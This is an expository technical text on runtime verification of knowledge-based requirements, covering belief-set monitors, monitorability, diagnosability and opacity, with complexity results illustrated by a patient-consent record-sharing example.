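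A negated K can be hard to notice in a rule. "The agent must not share the record once it knows that the patient has withdrawn consent" has no "not" before "knows", but in its formula, G(K_a P w → ¬d), K is on the left side of an implication, which counts as negated. The run {c}{w}{d} does not refute this rule. If {c}{}{d}{}… is also possible, the agent cannot tell whether the patient has withdrawn consent, and the system meets the rule. Many rules prohibit doing something *knowingly*, and one run cannot refute such a rule if the agent cannot see the fact in question.

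One observed run can refute the rule if the agent sees the fact. In every possible system, an agent that sees w and remembers what it saw knows P w exactly when P w is true. One can then replace K_a P w with P w before applying the test, and the run {c}{w}{d} refutes the rule. The same replacement works for any formula whose truth depends only on what the agent has observed so far.

Some requirements specify both what an agent must know and what it must not know. In the dining cryptographers protocol, cryptographer 1 must learn that one of the other two paid but must not learn which. A monitor can check the two parts separately, since refuting either one refutes the whole requirement. A single run can refute the learning part, for example if the announcements indicate that one of the others paid when nobody did, but no single run can refute the secrecy part.

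### Single-trace monitorability

A requirement is monitorable if a verdict always remains reachable, which depends on what counts as an observation. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) gives a general definition of monitorability that leaves the type of observation open. For LTL an observation is a finite trace, and for HyperLTL it is a finite set of finite traces. With finite traces, G a and F a are both monitorable, since a step without a refutes the first and a step with a confirms the second. G F a ("a happens again and again") is not monitorable, because any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it or to violate it.

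Damanafshan and Fallah study the case where a requirement is about a set of traces but the monitor has only one, as with a live service. They call the corresponding notion *single-trace monitorability*. Their main result for an unknown system is that only hyperproperties in one small class are monitorable.

The derivation above is consistent with this, at least for requirements about knowledge. Under the gray-box definition, if an observation is a prefix of a single run, none of the five forms in the table is monitorable. This is obvious for the three that no run can refute or confirm. For knows-that and third-party, t1 shows why. Once the patient has consented at step 1, P c stays true forever, so no later event can refute either requirement, and no event can confirm them. An ordinary monitor for the plain rule about events returns true at this point, but a monitor that checks whether the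 *system* meets the requirement stays undecided forever.

The version for current consent, by contrast, is monitorable with a single run, although the only possible verdict is "false". Whatever has happened so far, the patient may withdraw consent at the next step and the agent may share the record at the step after that, which would refute the requirement. This argument does not show that the version belongs to the class that Damanafshan and Fallah identify, since their formal definition may differ from the gray-box definition adapted here.

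A monitor can be useful even when the requirement is not monitorable. A monitor for the knows-that requirement still detects the sharing on t2, and it needs no more resources than a monitor for G(d → P c). Its operator only has to know that the absence of an alarm on a run like t1 is no evidence that the agent knew anything. The monitor's inability to reach a verdict on t1 also depends on having only one run. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* shows that if some set of observed traces can refute a universal requirement, then every observed set can be extended to one that refutes it. A monitor that collects several runs can still find a violation when a later run is added, but a monitor that follows a single run can only wait for that run to continue.

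### Knowing some of the traces

A richer log might help. Achilleos and colleagues describe earlier work by Aceto and colleagues in which the events in a trace also record what the system could or could not have done at that point. Notes about single steps would not be enough in the consent case. At the start of t1, such a note would record that the patient might not have consented, which is true in System 1, because of t3, but also in System 3. The two systems differ in whether a confirmation can arrive after the patient has failed to consent, and t1 never reaches that situation.

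The monitor therefore needs information about whole traces. Damanafshan and Fallah extend single-trace monitorability to monitors that have a lower or upper approximation of the system's set of traces. A lower approximation contains only traces that the system has, while an upper approximation contains every trace the system has and possibly others. Damanafshan and Fallah also study which ways of combining monitorable requirements give another monitorable requirement.

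The agent knows less when more traces are possible, and this determines how each kind of approximation helps. If K is never negated, a lower approximation helps to refute the requirement. Suppose the operator of the hospital's system knows that t2 is possible, perhaps because a clerk has made that mistake before, and the monitor now observes {c}{m}{d}. Neither fact alone refutes knows-whether, but together they do, because {c}{m}{d} and {}{m}{d} are the two prefixes that prove a violation.

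An upper approximation helps show that the agent did know. If the system has no traces other than t1 and t3, then the agent knows of the consent when it shares the record on t1, whether or not t3 is really possible. The approximation can even show that one run meets the knows-that requirement when the system as a whole might not. Suppose that {}{}{d}{}…, on which the agent shares the record without any confirmation, might also be possible. The system may then violate the requirement, but the agent can tell that trace apart from t1, so it still knew on t1.

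When the requirement is that the agent stay ignorant, the two kinds of approximation swap roles. If t1 and t3 are the only possible traces, the confirmation on t1 reveals the consent, so the upper approximation helps refute the requirement. If t2 is certainly possible, the agent can never be sure of the consent on t1, so the lower approximation helps show that this run meets the requirement. The system may still violate it, because the agent may learn the secret on some other trace.

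## Monitoring knowledge on one run with a model of the system

An upper approximation of a system can show that an agent knew something, a lower one can show that it did not, and an exact model can show either. Bollig turns a finite model into a *knowledge monitor*, a procedure that reads an agent's observations one at a time and reports after each whether the agent knows a given fact φ. Such a monitor can determine whether the agent knew of the consent when it shared the record, which the log of t1 leaves open.

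### The algorithm

The model is a Büchi automaton, which has finitely many states and arrows between them. Each arrow's label is the set of propositions that hold at that step. Some states are accepting, and the system's traces are the label sequences along infinite paths that start at the initial state and visit accepting states infinitely often.

1. *Mark.* Build an automaton that has the same traces and whose states carry a mark, 1 or 0. On every trace, the state after step k has mark 1 exactly when φ holds at step k.
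2. *Start.* Begin with the set that contains only the initial state.
3. *Update.* When the agent observes o, follow every arrow that leaves a state in the current set and looks like o to the agent. The states at the ends of these arrows form the new set.
4. *Report.* The agent knows φ if every state in the set has mark 1.

Bollig calls the current set the *belief set* and proves by induction that it always contains exactly the states that the automaton can reach on some prefix that produces the agent's observations. If all these states have mark 1, φ holds now on every trace that the agent cannot distinguish from the run, which is the definition of K_a φ.

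Marking is easy for facts about the past. For P c, two copies of each state are enough, one for "no consent so far" and one for "consent has been given". Facts about the future are harder because the present state may not determine them. For example, after a confirmation the agent may wait any number of steps before it shares the record, or may never share it. To mark where F d holds, the automaton needs two versions of the waiting state. The agent must eventually share from the version with mark 1 and never shares from the version with mark 0. The accepting states exclude a path that stays in the mark 1 version forever.

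This method can leave states in the automaton that have no accepting path from them. Bollig removes these states before computing belief sets, because otherwise the monitor could miss knowledge. For example, on t3 in System 1, the agent knows from step 2 on that it will never share the record. If a leftover state required the record to be shared later, that state would stay in the belief set and the monitor would never report this knowledge.

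### The run t1, step by step

For the consent systems, we can name a state by its trace and step. For example, t1.2 is the state after two steps of t1. States t1.3 and t2.3 have arrows back to themselves for the empty steps that follow. Trace t3 needs only one state because all its steps are empty. For the fact P c, the states of t1 have mark 1 and those of t2 and t3 have mark 0.

| Step of t1 | The agent observes | Belief set in System 1 | Knows P c? | Belief set in System 3 | Knows P c? |
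|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {} | {t1.1, t3} | no | {t1.1, t2.1, t3} | no |
| 2 | {m} | {t1.2} | yes | {t1.2, t2.2} | no |
| 3 | {d} | {t1.3} | yes | {t1.3, t2.3} | no |
| Later | {} | {t1.3} | yes | {t1.3, t2.3} | no |

The confirmation at step 2 removes t3 in both systems, because the only arrow leaving t3 is empty. In System 1 the candidates shrink from {t1, t3} to {t1}. In System 3 they shrink from {t1, t2, t3} to {t1, t2} and stay there, so the monitor never reports knowledge.

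To check a requirement on the run, one adds an alarm condition. For knows-that, the alarm goes off if d holds while some state in the belief set has mark 0. This happens at step 3 in System 3 and never in System 1. For knows-whether, it goes off if d holds while the set contains both marks. For the ignorance requirement, with consent as the secret, it goes off as soon as every mark is 1, which happens at step 2 in System 1. If the alarm has not gone off, this means only that this run has not violated the requirement so far.

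### What it costs

An automaton with n states has 2ⁿ possible belief sets. With 40 states that is about a trillion, too many to list in a table in advance. But a monitor can compute each set from the previous one, so it only needs to store the current set, which takes one bit per state. Many sets also never occur. The automaton for System 3 has eight states and 256 possible sets, but only five non-empty sets can arise.

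Monitoring nested knowledge takes more computation. To evaluate K_a K_u P c, the monitor must determine at which steps of each candidate trace the officer knows of the consent. Bollig therefore builds the officer's knowledge monitor first and runs it alongside the system. Each state of the combined automaton pairs a system state with the officer's belief set, and has mark 1 if every state in that belief set has mark 1. The agent's belief sets are then sets of these pairs. For a system with three states, marking P c gives up to six states, so the officer has up to 2⁶ = 64 belief sets and there are up to 3 × 64 = 192 pairs. The agent then has up to 2¹⁹² belief sets, a 58-digit number.

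Each further level of nesting adds another exponential. Two knowledge operators side by side do not add one, and neither does K_a K_a φ, which means the same as K_a φ.

The same marked automaton can also be used to check whether the whole system satisfies a formula. The system violates φ exactly when the automaton for φ has an accepting path whose state after step 1 has mark 0. This procedure always terminates, but its running time is *non-elementary*, which means that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds it for all formulas. Bollig credits van der Meyden and Shilov with identifying this growth in 1999. Model checking for plain LTL, by comparison, is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

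Many practical requirements avoid the worst case. Bollig shows that detection within D steps can be checked in polynomial time if D counts towards the size of the input. Two prefixes are enough to prove a violation, so the checker only has to step through pairs of states. A system with 1,000 states has a million such pairs. The same search works for knows-whether and the third-party requirement.

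The ignorance requirement is harder, because the checker has to show that a harmless trace exists for every revealing one. Bollig proves that this problem is PSPACE-complete. For the lower bound, he takes a finite automaton N and builds a system in which any word may follow if the secret event happens, but only words that N accepts may follow if it does not. The observer sees the word but not the secret event. The secret is safe exactly when N accepts every word, because a word that N rejects would reveal that the event happened. Deciding whether an automaton accepts every word is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

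### When the model is wrong

The monitor computes what the agent would know if the model were exact. The effect of an error depends on its direction.

Adding traces to the model can remove an agent's knowledge of a plain temporal fact but cannot create it. So if the model contains every real trace and some that cannot happen, the monitor's reports that the agent knows such a fact are correct, but its reports that the agent does not know may be wrong. If the model omits real traces and adds none, reports of ignorance are correct, but reports of knowledge may be wrong.

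| Model | Real system | Run | Report at step 3 | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 3 | System 1 | t1 | the agent does not know of the consent | it knows |
| System 1 | System 3 | t1 | the agent knows of the consent | it does not know |
| System 1 | System 3 | t2 | the agent knows of the consent | there was no consent |

The last two rows show what happens if a modeller forgets that a clerk can tick the wrong box. On t2 the monitor reports that the agent knows something false, because {}{m}{d} fits only t1 in the model. The agent's later observations do not reveal the mistake, since t1 and t2 always look the same to it.

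A modeller who has to check the knows-that requirement should therefore include doubtful traces. This may cause false alarms, but if the monitor raises no alarm when the agent shares the record, the agent did know. Including doubtful traces is dangerous for the ignorance requirement, because a trace that the system cannot produce and that lacks the secret event can make the monitor report that the agent is still ignorant after it has learned the secret.

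Many models include impossible traces by design. Bollig calls a model *gray-box* if it leaves some details open, such as how the environment behaves, and allows every possibility for them. Reports of knowledge based on such a model are still sound as long as the model includes every real trace.

These rules can fail when φ is itself about knowledge. Suppose System 3 is the model of System 1, and the check at step 2 of t1 is whether the agent knows that the officer does *not* know of the consent. In the model the answer is yes, because a false confirmation is always possible there and the agent can work that out. This answer is wrong for the real system, where the officer does know. Extra traces can make somebody ignorant in the model, and another agent can then appear to know of that ignorance. The report is sound for formulas such as K_a K_u P c, where no knowledge operator is negated.

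An implementation must also handle observations that fit no trace of the model. If System 1 is the model and the agent shares the record at step 2 without a confirmation, the belief set becomes empty. Every state in an empty set has mark 1, so step 4 of the algorithm would report both that the agent knows of the consent and that it knows there was none. Bollig's correctness theorem covers only observations that the model allows, so the program has to test for the empty set separately.

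### Assumption-based runtime verification

*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, by Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, describes a monitor that evaluates an LTL formula on a partially observed system and uses a model to reason about the rest. Its verdict is true, false, inconclusive, or *out-of-model* if no trace of the model fits the observations. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems* (Tian, 2022) explains that the models are called assumptions because a real implementation may behave differently from its model. An earlier method by Leucker required the model to contain every real trace and left the output undefined otherwise.

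The monitor keeps two belief sets, one for the model's traces on which the formula holds and one for those on which it fails. If both sets contain possible traces, the verdict is inconclusive. If only one does, the verdict is true or false accordingly, and if neither does, it is out-of-model. For finite systems, the program represents each set by a *binary decision diagram*, a compact form of a logical formula, to avoid listing the states one by one.

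The formulas contain no knowledge operators, but the monitor can still report knowledge through *resets*. Normally a monitor evaluates a formula from step 1 of the run. A reset makes it evaluate the formula from the current step, while still excluding the traces that earlier observations ruled out. Suppose the monitor receives only the agent's observations, its formula is P c, and a reset occurs at every step. The verdict is then true exactly when P c holds now on every trace that fits those observations, which is the condition for K_a P c to hold.

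| Verdict on P c with a reset at every step | What it means for the agent |
|---|---|
| True | It knows that the patient consented |
| False | It knows that the patient did not consent |
| Inconclusive | It knows neither |
| Out-of-model | Its observations contradict the model |

The verdict on t1 with System 1 as the model is inconclusive at step 1 and true from step 2 on. With System 3 as the model, it stays inconclusive. This method handles only a single knowledge operator in front of an LTL formula, so nested knowledge still requires Bollig's construction.

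Cimatti and colleagues also state that if one model's traces are a subset of another's, the smaller model gives a verdict that is the same or more definite, where out-of-model counts as the most definite. The table of model errors shows the same pattern. A more definite verdict is an improvement only if the system cannot produce the traces that the smaller model leaves out.

With a good model of the system, a monitor can detect violations that it would otherwise detect later or not at all. In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta describe a water tank whose temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is on, up to 100, and falls at the same rate while it is off. A fault switches the heater off permanently. The monitor sees the temperature and the "on" command but not the fault, and the requirement is that after every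 "on" command the water eventually reaches 100 degrees. After the readings 0, 20 and 10, a monitor without a model is inconclusive, since the water might still heat up. With the model, the verdict is false, because only a fault could have made the temperature drop. If the deadline is seven steps and the water is still below 40 degrees after four, the monitor can report the violation three steps early, because the water can gain at most 60 degrees in the remaining steps.

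The temperature is a real number, so this system has infinitely many states and decision diagrams are no longer enough. Cimatti and colleagues compare several methods, all built into a tool called NuRV. The methods took the following total times to monitor two requirements over the three readings on a laptop.

| Method | Time for the heater example |
|---|---|
| Run a model checker on the whole trace so far | 2.3 s |
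| Update belief sets, stored as formulas over numbers | 13 s |
| Extend a bounded search with each new observation | 0.9 s |

The heater trace is too short for belief sets to save time. On traces of medium length, updating belief sets was about ten times as fast as checking the whole trace again, and the incremental search was about ten times as fast as updating belief sets. The longer tests used a standard collection of 55 requirement patterns, and the incremental search was still faster for most of them. For infinite systems, the stored formulas can grow without limit in the worst case. Cimatti and colleagues think the approach suits systems with infrequent observations, such as planetary explorers. A verdict that takes a second would be fast enough for an agent that asks for consent a few times an hour but too slow for a controller that acts many times per second.

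Finite-state monitors can run without the model checker. In *NuRV*, Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) report that their tool generated Java monitors about 200 times as fast as a similar tool, RV-Monitor, and that the monitors ran two to five times as fast. According to Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *NuRV* page, the tool can also generate code in C, C++, Python and several other languages. Users can also export a monitor as a model and verify it with a model checker. None of these timings is for a knowledge requirement. Tian points out that monitoring under assumptions is in general as complex as model checking. The usual description of runtime verification as lightweight may therefore no longer apply.

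### When the monitor and the agent see different things

So far the monitor has received exactly what the agent observes. In practice it often reads a central log that also contains information the agent cannot see, and it must delete that information before it updates the agent's belief set. If it leaves c in, it computes what someone reading the log would know. In System 3, the belief set for t1 is then {t1.1} after the first step, and the monitor wrongly reports that the agent knows of the consent before any confirmation has arrived.

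The monitor still needs the surplus to check the third-party requirement. Suppose System 1 also contains t4, on which a false confirmation arrives and nobody shares anything, and the actual run is t1. The officer sees only m, so after three steps her belief set is {t1.3, t4.3} and she does not know of the consent. The log records d at step 3, so the alarm should go off. The monitor needs d to decide when to check the officer's knowledge, but it must not use d to compute that knowledge. If it did, it would eliminate t4, conclude that she knows of the consent, and miss the violation.

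A monitor can also use the full log to detect a wrong model. If the model is System 1 and the real run is t2, the agent's observations fit the model. But a monitor that also sees c detects a confirmation without consent, which no trace of System 1 contains. It can report out-of-model at step 2, before the agent shares the record. On t1 it detects no error, even if the real system also allows t2.

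When a requirement concerns several agents, Bollig gives each agent its own monitor and filters the log separately for each. The monitors' results can then be combined. For example, suppose every withdrawal of consent triggers a notice at the next step, sent to either the agent or the officer. Neither learns of every withdrawal, but each withdrawal is reported by at least one of their monitors, so the requirement "the agent or the officer knows" is met.

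A monitor that sees less than the agent cannot reconstruct the agent's belief set. It can determine only whether it knows that the agent knows, which requires the nested construction. For example, suppose an auditor sees d but not m. At step 2 of t1 in System 1, the auditor has seen nothing, so both t1 and t3 are possible. The agent knows of the consent on t1 but not on t3, so the auditor cannot tell whether the agent knows. At step 3 the sharing rules out t3, so the auditor knows that the agent knows. In System 3, t1 and t2 both remain possible after the sharing. The agent does not know of the consent on either, so the auditor can establish a violation without seeing the confirmation or the patient's answer.

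In Bollig's example with the hidden bit, what b sees reveals the bit and what a sees does not. A monitor with a's view can still establish that b knows something, without finding out what. At step 3 it has two pairs in its belief set:

- The bit is 1, and b's belief set contains only the state for 1.
- The bit is 0, and b's belief set contains only the state for 0.

In both pairs b knows the value of the bit, so the monitor reports that b knows *whether* it is 1. It cannot report that b knows *that* it is 1, because this is true in only one of the pairs. The first report is enough to check a rule that requires only knowing whether. For example, an auditor could confirm that an agent had found out whether a patient consented before closing a case, without seeing the answer.

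A monitor may also receive less information because a sensor or a log fails. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, warn that standard monitors treat a missing proposition as false. In their case study, a rover inspects barrels in a nuclear facility, and one requirement is that it move on to the next barrel after finding no cut. A standard monitor returns true if the trace contains no report of a cut, even if the rover could not have detected one. They replace each proposition with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false", so that a trace can contain neither when the truth is unknown.

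The same mistake can make a correct model look wrong. Suppose the monitor for System 1 reads a log that has lost the entry for m at step 2. If the monitor takes the gap to mean that no confirmation arrived, only t3 remains possible. The sharing at step 3 then contradicts t3, and the verdict is out-of-model. If the monitor instead treats m as unknown at step 2, both t1 and t3 remain possible until the sharing rules out t3. The monitor can then infer that the confirmation arrived and that the agent knew of the consent.

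## Checking in advance that the monitor can reach a verdict

In System 3, a monitor that observes only m and d and checks the plain rule "no sharing before consent" stays undecided forever once a confirmation has arrived. Undecided is the correct answer each time, but installing the monitor would be pointless for any run with a confirmation. We can discover this before the system runs by searching the model.

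### Prefixes after which no verdict can come

Pnueli and Zaks introduced the usual definition of monitorability in 2006. As Bauer and colleagues restate it, a property is monitorable with respect to an observed prefix if a monitor might still report that it is violated or satisfied. The property as a whole is monitorable if this is true after every prefix. A prefix is *good* if the verdict after it is true and *bad* if the verdict is false. It is *ugly* if no extension of it is good or bad, so a monitorable property is one without ugly prefixes.

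The standard example of a non-monitorable property is G F p, "p happens again and again". If p means that the agent asks the patient to renew consent, every prefix is ugly, because the agent can always stop asking permanently or start asking regularly. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives a more familiar example, "every request is eventually followed by a grant", where a new request can overturn a verdict of true and a late grant can overturn a verdict of false.

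Some properties have ugly prefixes only on certain runs. For example, Bollig lists X p ∨ G F p as not monitorable, although the monitor can give the verdict true if p holds at step 2. Otherwise the formula depends on G F p alone, and the monitor can never reach a verdict.

Definitions of monitorability differ in strictness. The formula F c ∨ G r, where r means that the record is sealed, means "the patient consents at some point, or the record stays sealed forever". It is monitorable by Pnueli and Zaks's definition, because consent could still come at any point and would prove the formula true. It is not monitorable by the definition of Amara and colleagues, who require a monitor that detects every violation or one that detects every satisfaction. If nobody ever consents, the formula is true if the record stays sealed forever and false if somebody unseals it, but no finite prefix proves either.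 *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) arranges the existing definitions in a hierarchy by the guarantees each requires of a monitor.

Even a monitorable property may never get a verdict on a particular run. For example, the plain rule ¬d W c is monitorable without a model, but its monitor never reaches a verdict on t3.

### Monitorability with a model and a partial view

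Bollig extends the definition to observers who have a model of the system but see only part of each step. A requirement φ is monitorable in a system S for agent a if, for every observation sequence u that S can produce, there is a continuation v such that

- S can also produce uv, and
- after uv, the agent knows that φ holds on the run or knows that φ fails on it.

"Holds on the run" means φ holds at step 1. Since the monitor is at a later step, Bollig writes this as P(first ∧ φ), where "first" is true only at step 1.

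Monitorability now depends on the system as well as the formula. If the model guarantees that the agent asks for renewal every 30 steps, the monitor can return true for G F p immediately. But a monitor that sees only part of the system may be unable to reach a verdict, as with the plain rule in System 3. The table compares that rule with the knows-that requirement, G(d → K_a P c), for a monitor that sees what the agent sees.

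| Observed so far | Traces that fit | Verdict on the plain rule | Verdict on knows-that |
|---|---|---|---|
| {} | t1, t2, t3 | undecided | undecided |
| {}{} | t3 | true | true |
| {}{m} | t1, t2 | undecided for ever | false |

After the confirmation, the monitor cannot reach a verdict on the plain rule. But it can establish that this run violates the knows-that requirement, because on both t1 and t2 the agent is about to share the record without knowing of any consent.

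The knows-that requirement is monitorable in every system if the monitor has an exact model and the agent's view. The agent sees d, and its knowledge depends only on its observations, so these observations determine at each step whether d → K_a P c holds. If, after any observation sequence, some possible continuation leads to a step where the condition fails, the verdict after that continuation is false. If there is no such continuation, the monitor can already give a verdict, which is false if the condition has failed before and true if it has not. The same argument covers the knows-whether and ignorance requirements. It also covers the third-party requirement if the monitor sees d and everything the officer sees. For each of these requirements, a monitor with no information about the system cannot always reach a verdict.

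For other requirements, Bollig gives a decision procedure:

1. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the observation sequences that the system can produce.
2. Build two knowledge monitors, one that reports when the agent knows that φ holds on the run and one that reports when it knows that φ fails.
3. Combine the three into a product, whose states record where each of them is after the same observations.
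4. From every state that a possible observation sequence reaches, check whether a further possible sequence leads to a state where one of the two monitors reports knowledge.

The requirement is monitorable if step 4 succeeds for every such state. For the plain rule in System 3, the belief set after the confirmation is {t1.2, t2.2}. The only possible next observation leads to {t1.3, t2.3}, which repeats forever. The rule holds on t1 and fails on t2, so neither monitor ever reports knowledge, and the check fails.

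The automaton from step 1 keeps impossible observations out of the search. Without it, the search could reach an empty belief set and find a verdict that no real run can produce.

The number of product states can grow exponentially with the size of the model, because the knowledge monitors track sets of states. Bollig reports that deciding monitorability is PSPACE-complete for properties given as Büchi automata, even with full observation and no model.

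### Detection as diagnosability

The detection requirement needs a different check. If every run of a system satisfies G(w → F K_a P w), the verdict is true from the first step, so the operator cannot learn from it whether the patient has withdrawn consent. The operator needs an alarm, which is possible only if withdrawals affect what the agent sees. Checking whether they do is the problem of *diagnosability*.

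Bollig illustrates diagnosability with four systems, S1 to S4, which are unrelated to Systems 1 to 3. In the version here, the patient has already consented, and the agent sees a status signal h and a notice n but not the withdrawal w. Each system has one trace without a withdrawal, {h}{h}{h}…. Its other traces begin with zero or more {h} steps and continue as follows.

| System | From the withdrawal onwards | When the agent knows of it |
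|---|---|---|
| S1 | {h, w}{h}{n}{n}… | after two steps |
| S2 | {h, w}{h}{h}… | never |
| S3 | {w}{h}{h}… | at once |
| S4 | {h, w}, then any finite number of {h}, then {n}{n}… | eventually, with no limit on the delay |

In S3 nobody sends a notice, but the status signal is missing at the step of the withdrawal, and this happens on no other trace. Detection here depends on synchrony. An agent that does not notice empty steps would see only an unbroken series of status signals and never learn of the withdrawal. (One example in Bollig's notes states that immediate detection fails in all four systems. The reason given there is that the status signal accompanies the withdrawal, which is not true of S3, and a later example in the notes correctly says that detection in S3 takes no steps.)

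S4 meets the detection requirement only if there is no deadline, like the earlier example of a notice with unlimited delay. A finite automaton can describe S4 because its accepting states exclude the traces on which the notice never arrives. A modeller who assumes that messages arrive "eventually" excludes traces in the same way. Bollig notes that eventual detection in a finite-state system no longer implies detection within some fixed number of steps when such traces are excluded.

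The delay also limits what an agent can conclude when no notice has come. Bollig proves that a system detects every withdrawal within D steps if and only if, from step D + 1 onwards, an agent on a run without withdrawals knows that nobody had withdrawn D steps earlier. An agent in S1 that has seen no notice by step 10 therefore knows that consent stood at step 8, but it cannot rule out a withdrawal at step 9 or 10. If a rule lets it share the record only when it knows that consent is current, it can never meet that condition. An agent in S3 can, because the status signal at the current step shows that nobody is withdrawing at that step.

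The equivalence fails when several parties share the task. If each withdrawal triggers a notice to either the agent or the officer, one who receives no notice cannot conclude that there was no withdrawal, because the notice may have gone to the other.

### The test for a fixed delay

As the classification of the requirements showed, two traces are enough to prove that a system misses a deadline of D steps. In one, the patient withdraws at some step k. The other has no withdrawal up to step k + D and looks the same to the agent until then. Bollig leaves turning this into a polynomial-time test as an exercise. Cassez (2010), in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, describes a suitable product automaton, which runs two copies of the system side by side and lets them take only steps that produce the same observations. The first copy has a counter that starts at 0 when the patient withdraws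 and goes up by one at each later step. The second copy can take only steps without a withdrawal. The system fails the test if the counter can reach D. In Cassez's version, a copy can also make unobservable moves on its own, but if the agent notices every step, both copies move together.

In S1 the counter reaches 1, because {h, w}{h} looks like {h}{h}. It cannot reach 2, because the second copy has no step that looks like the notice. S1 therefore fails the test for D = 1 and passes for D = 2. In S3 the counter never starts, since the second copy cannot match the missing status signal. In S2 and S4 the counter can reach any number.

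For a model with N states, the product has at most (D + 2) × N² states, because the counter is either not yet running or between 0 and D. With 100 states and a deadline of 20 steps, that is at most 220,000. As with knowledge monitors, the checker first has to remove states that have no accepting path.

Telling S2 from S4 requires searching for two infinite traces that look the same forever, only one of which contains a withdrawal. Only S2 has such a pair. Cassez shows that for finite-state systems this search amounts to checking whether a Büchi automaton accepts any trace, which standard tools can do.

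If a system passes the test for some D, the knowledge monitor for P w can serve as the alarm.

### Ignorance as opacity

A system is *opaque* if it meets the ignorance requirement G ¬K_a P s. If the secret is the withdrawal, S2 is opaque and the other three systems are not. A system can satisfy both detection and opacity for the same agent and event only if the event never happens. It can also fail both. For example, if we combine the traces of S1 and S2, the agent learns of some withdrawals but can't learn of the others.

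A runtime monitor can always reach a verdict on opacity, but an operator should still check it before the system runs. The agent may already know the secret by the time the monitor reports a violation. At best, the monitor reports it earlier, when the model shows that the agent is bound to learn the secret.

Checking opacity is PSPACE-complete. The checker looks for an observation sequence that fits only traces with the secret. Bollig shows that it can generate the belief sets one at a time instead of building the whole automaton, so it needs only polynomial memory, although it may still take exponential time.

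The stricter requirement that the agent never know *whether* the secret event happened is also PSPACE-complete. S2 also meets this requirement, because the agent never knows that the patient withdrew consent and never knows that the patient did not.

### Changing the design

These checks concern the design, so a better monitor cannot fix a failure. S2 fails the detection test because a withdrawal changes nothing the agent observes. One repair is to add an event the agent can observe. If the consent service sends a notice in place of the status signal, starting at the second step after each withdrawal, S2 becomes S1, and the agent learns of every withdrawal within two steps. The notice must never appear on a trace without a withdrawal, because otherwise the agent could not rely on it.

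The same repair can reveal the withdrawal to someone who should not learn of it. Suppose a research partner sees h but not n, and must not learn of withdrawals. S1 fails this requirement because the partner sees the status signal stop, while S2 meets it. If the service sends the notice *with* the status signal, so that the traces end in {h, n}{h, n}…, the agent still detects every withdrawal and the partner learns nothing. A designer can restore opacity by hiding an event from the observer or by allowing a harmless trace that looks the same.

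It also matters when the agent receives information. Suppose that in System 3 a correction arrives at step 4 whenever the confirmation was false. A monitor with the agent's view can then distinguish t1 from t2, so the plain rule becomes monitorable. The knows-that requirement still fails, because at step 3 the agent shares the record without knowing whether a correction will follow.

Instead of adding a new event, the specifier can weaken the requirement. S1 fails a one-step deadline, but a two-step deadline may be acceptable. S4 meets only the version without a deadline. For requirements that are not monitorable, *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) observes that every property has best safety and co-safety approximations, which are monitorable under mild assumptions. (Every trace that satisfies a co-safety property has a finite prefix that guarantees satisfaction.) For example,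 the rule (¬d W c) ∧ G F p requires the agent to share nothing before consent and to ask for renewal infinitely often. Its best safety approximation is ¬d W c, which a monitor can check. For G F p alone, the best safety approximation is true on every trace and therefore useless. The specifier can instead strengthen G F p by requiring the agent to ask at least once every 30 steps, because a monitor can detect a missed deadline from a finite prefix.

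### Real-time systems

If events can happen at any moment, a five-minute deadline can't be expressed as a fixed number of steps. The standard model for such systems is a *timed automaton*, a finite automaton with clocks that it can test and reset. Each event has a real-valued timestamp, and in Bollig's version the agent sees all the timestamps.

Timing alone can then be evidence. In an example from Cassez, the observer sees event a and later event b, but not the fault that may occur between them. Suppose a is the agent's query to a consent registry and b is the reply. If the patient has not withdrawn consent, the reply takes at most three minutes. If replies after a withdrawal always take longer than three minutes, the agent can tell the cases apart. If they can take any time over two minutes, a reply after 2.7 minutes fits both cases, and the agent never finds out whether the patient has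 withdrawn.

Adding knowledge to real-time requirements soon makes questions *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly for every system. Bollig proves this for the single formula G ¬K_a P s, so even opacity is undecidable. The proof adapts the one for discrete time by replacing the finite automaton with a timed one. Alur and Dill proved in 1994 that no algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton accepts every finite sequence of timestamped events.

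Whether detection is possible within a fixed time remains decidable. The checker again runs two copies of the system, with a clock in place of the counter, and tests whether the combined automaton accepts anything. Alur and Dill showed that this problem is decidable. According to Cassez, checking diagnosability is PSPACE-complete for timed automata.

| Question | Discrete steps | Real time |
|---|---|---|
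| Does a system meet a temporal requirement without K? | PSPACE-complete for LTL | decidable |
| Does it meet any given requirement with K? | decidable, but non-elementary | undecidable |
| Does the agent detect the event within a fixed delay? | polynomial time | decidable |
| Does the agent stay ignorant of the event? | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Is the requirement monitorable? | decidable | depends on how it is written |

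The last row concerns *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025), which studies requirements given as timed automata, without knowledge operators. The paper proves that monitorability is decidable for *deterministic* timed Muller automata, in which the events and their times determine the next state, and undecidable for nondeterministic timed Büchi automata. In the deterministic case, one can also compute bounds on how many events and how much time must pass before a verdict is possible. These bounds are useful to an operator because a monitorable requirement can still need a month of observation.

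For requirements written as formulas, Amara and colleagues give a condition that one can check by counting negations. In MTL, a version of LTL with time limits, a monitor can detect every violation of a formula if each "until" without a time limit is inside an odd number of negations. "Every request gets a grant within five minutes" meets this condition because the "until" in its G is inside one negation and the "until" for the grant has a time limit. Without the five-minute limit, the formula fails the condition because the "until" for the grant is inside two negations. Bollig shows that every formula of the form G ψ, where ψ refers only to the present and past, is monitorable by Pnueli and Zaks's definition. He leaves open whether monitorability is decidable for his full timed logic without knowledge.

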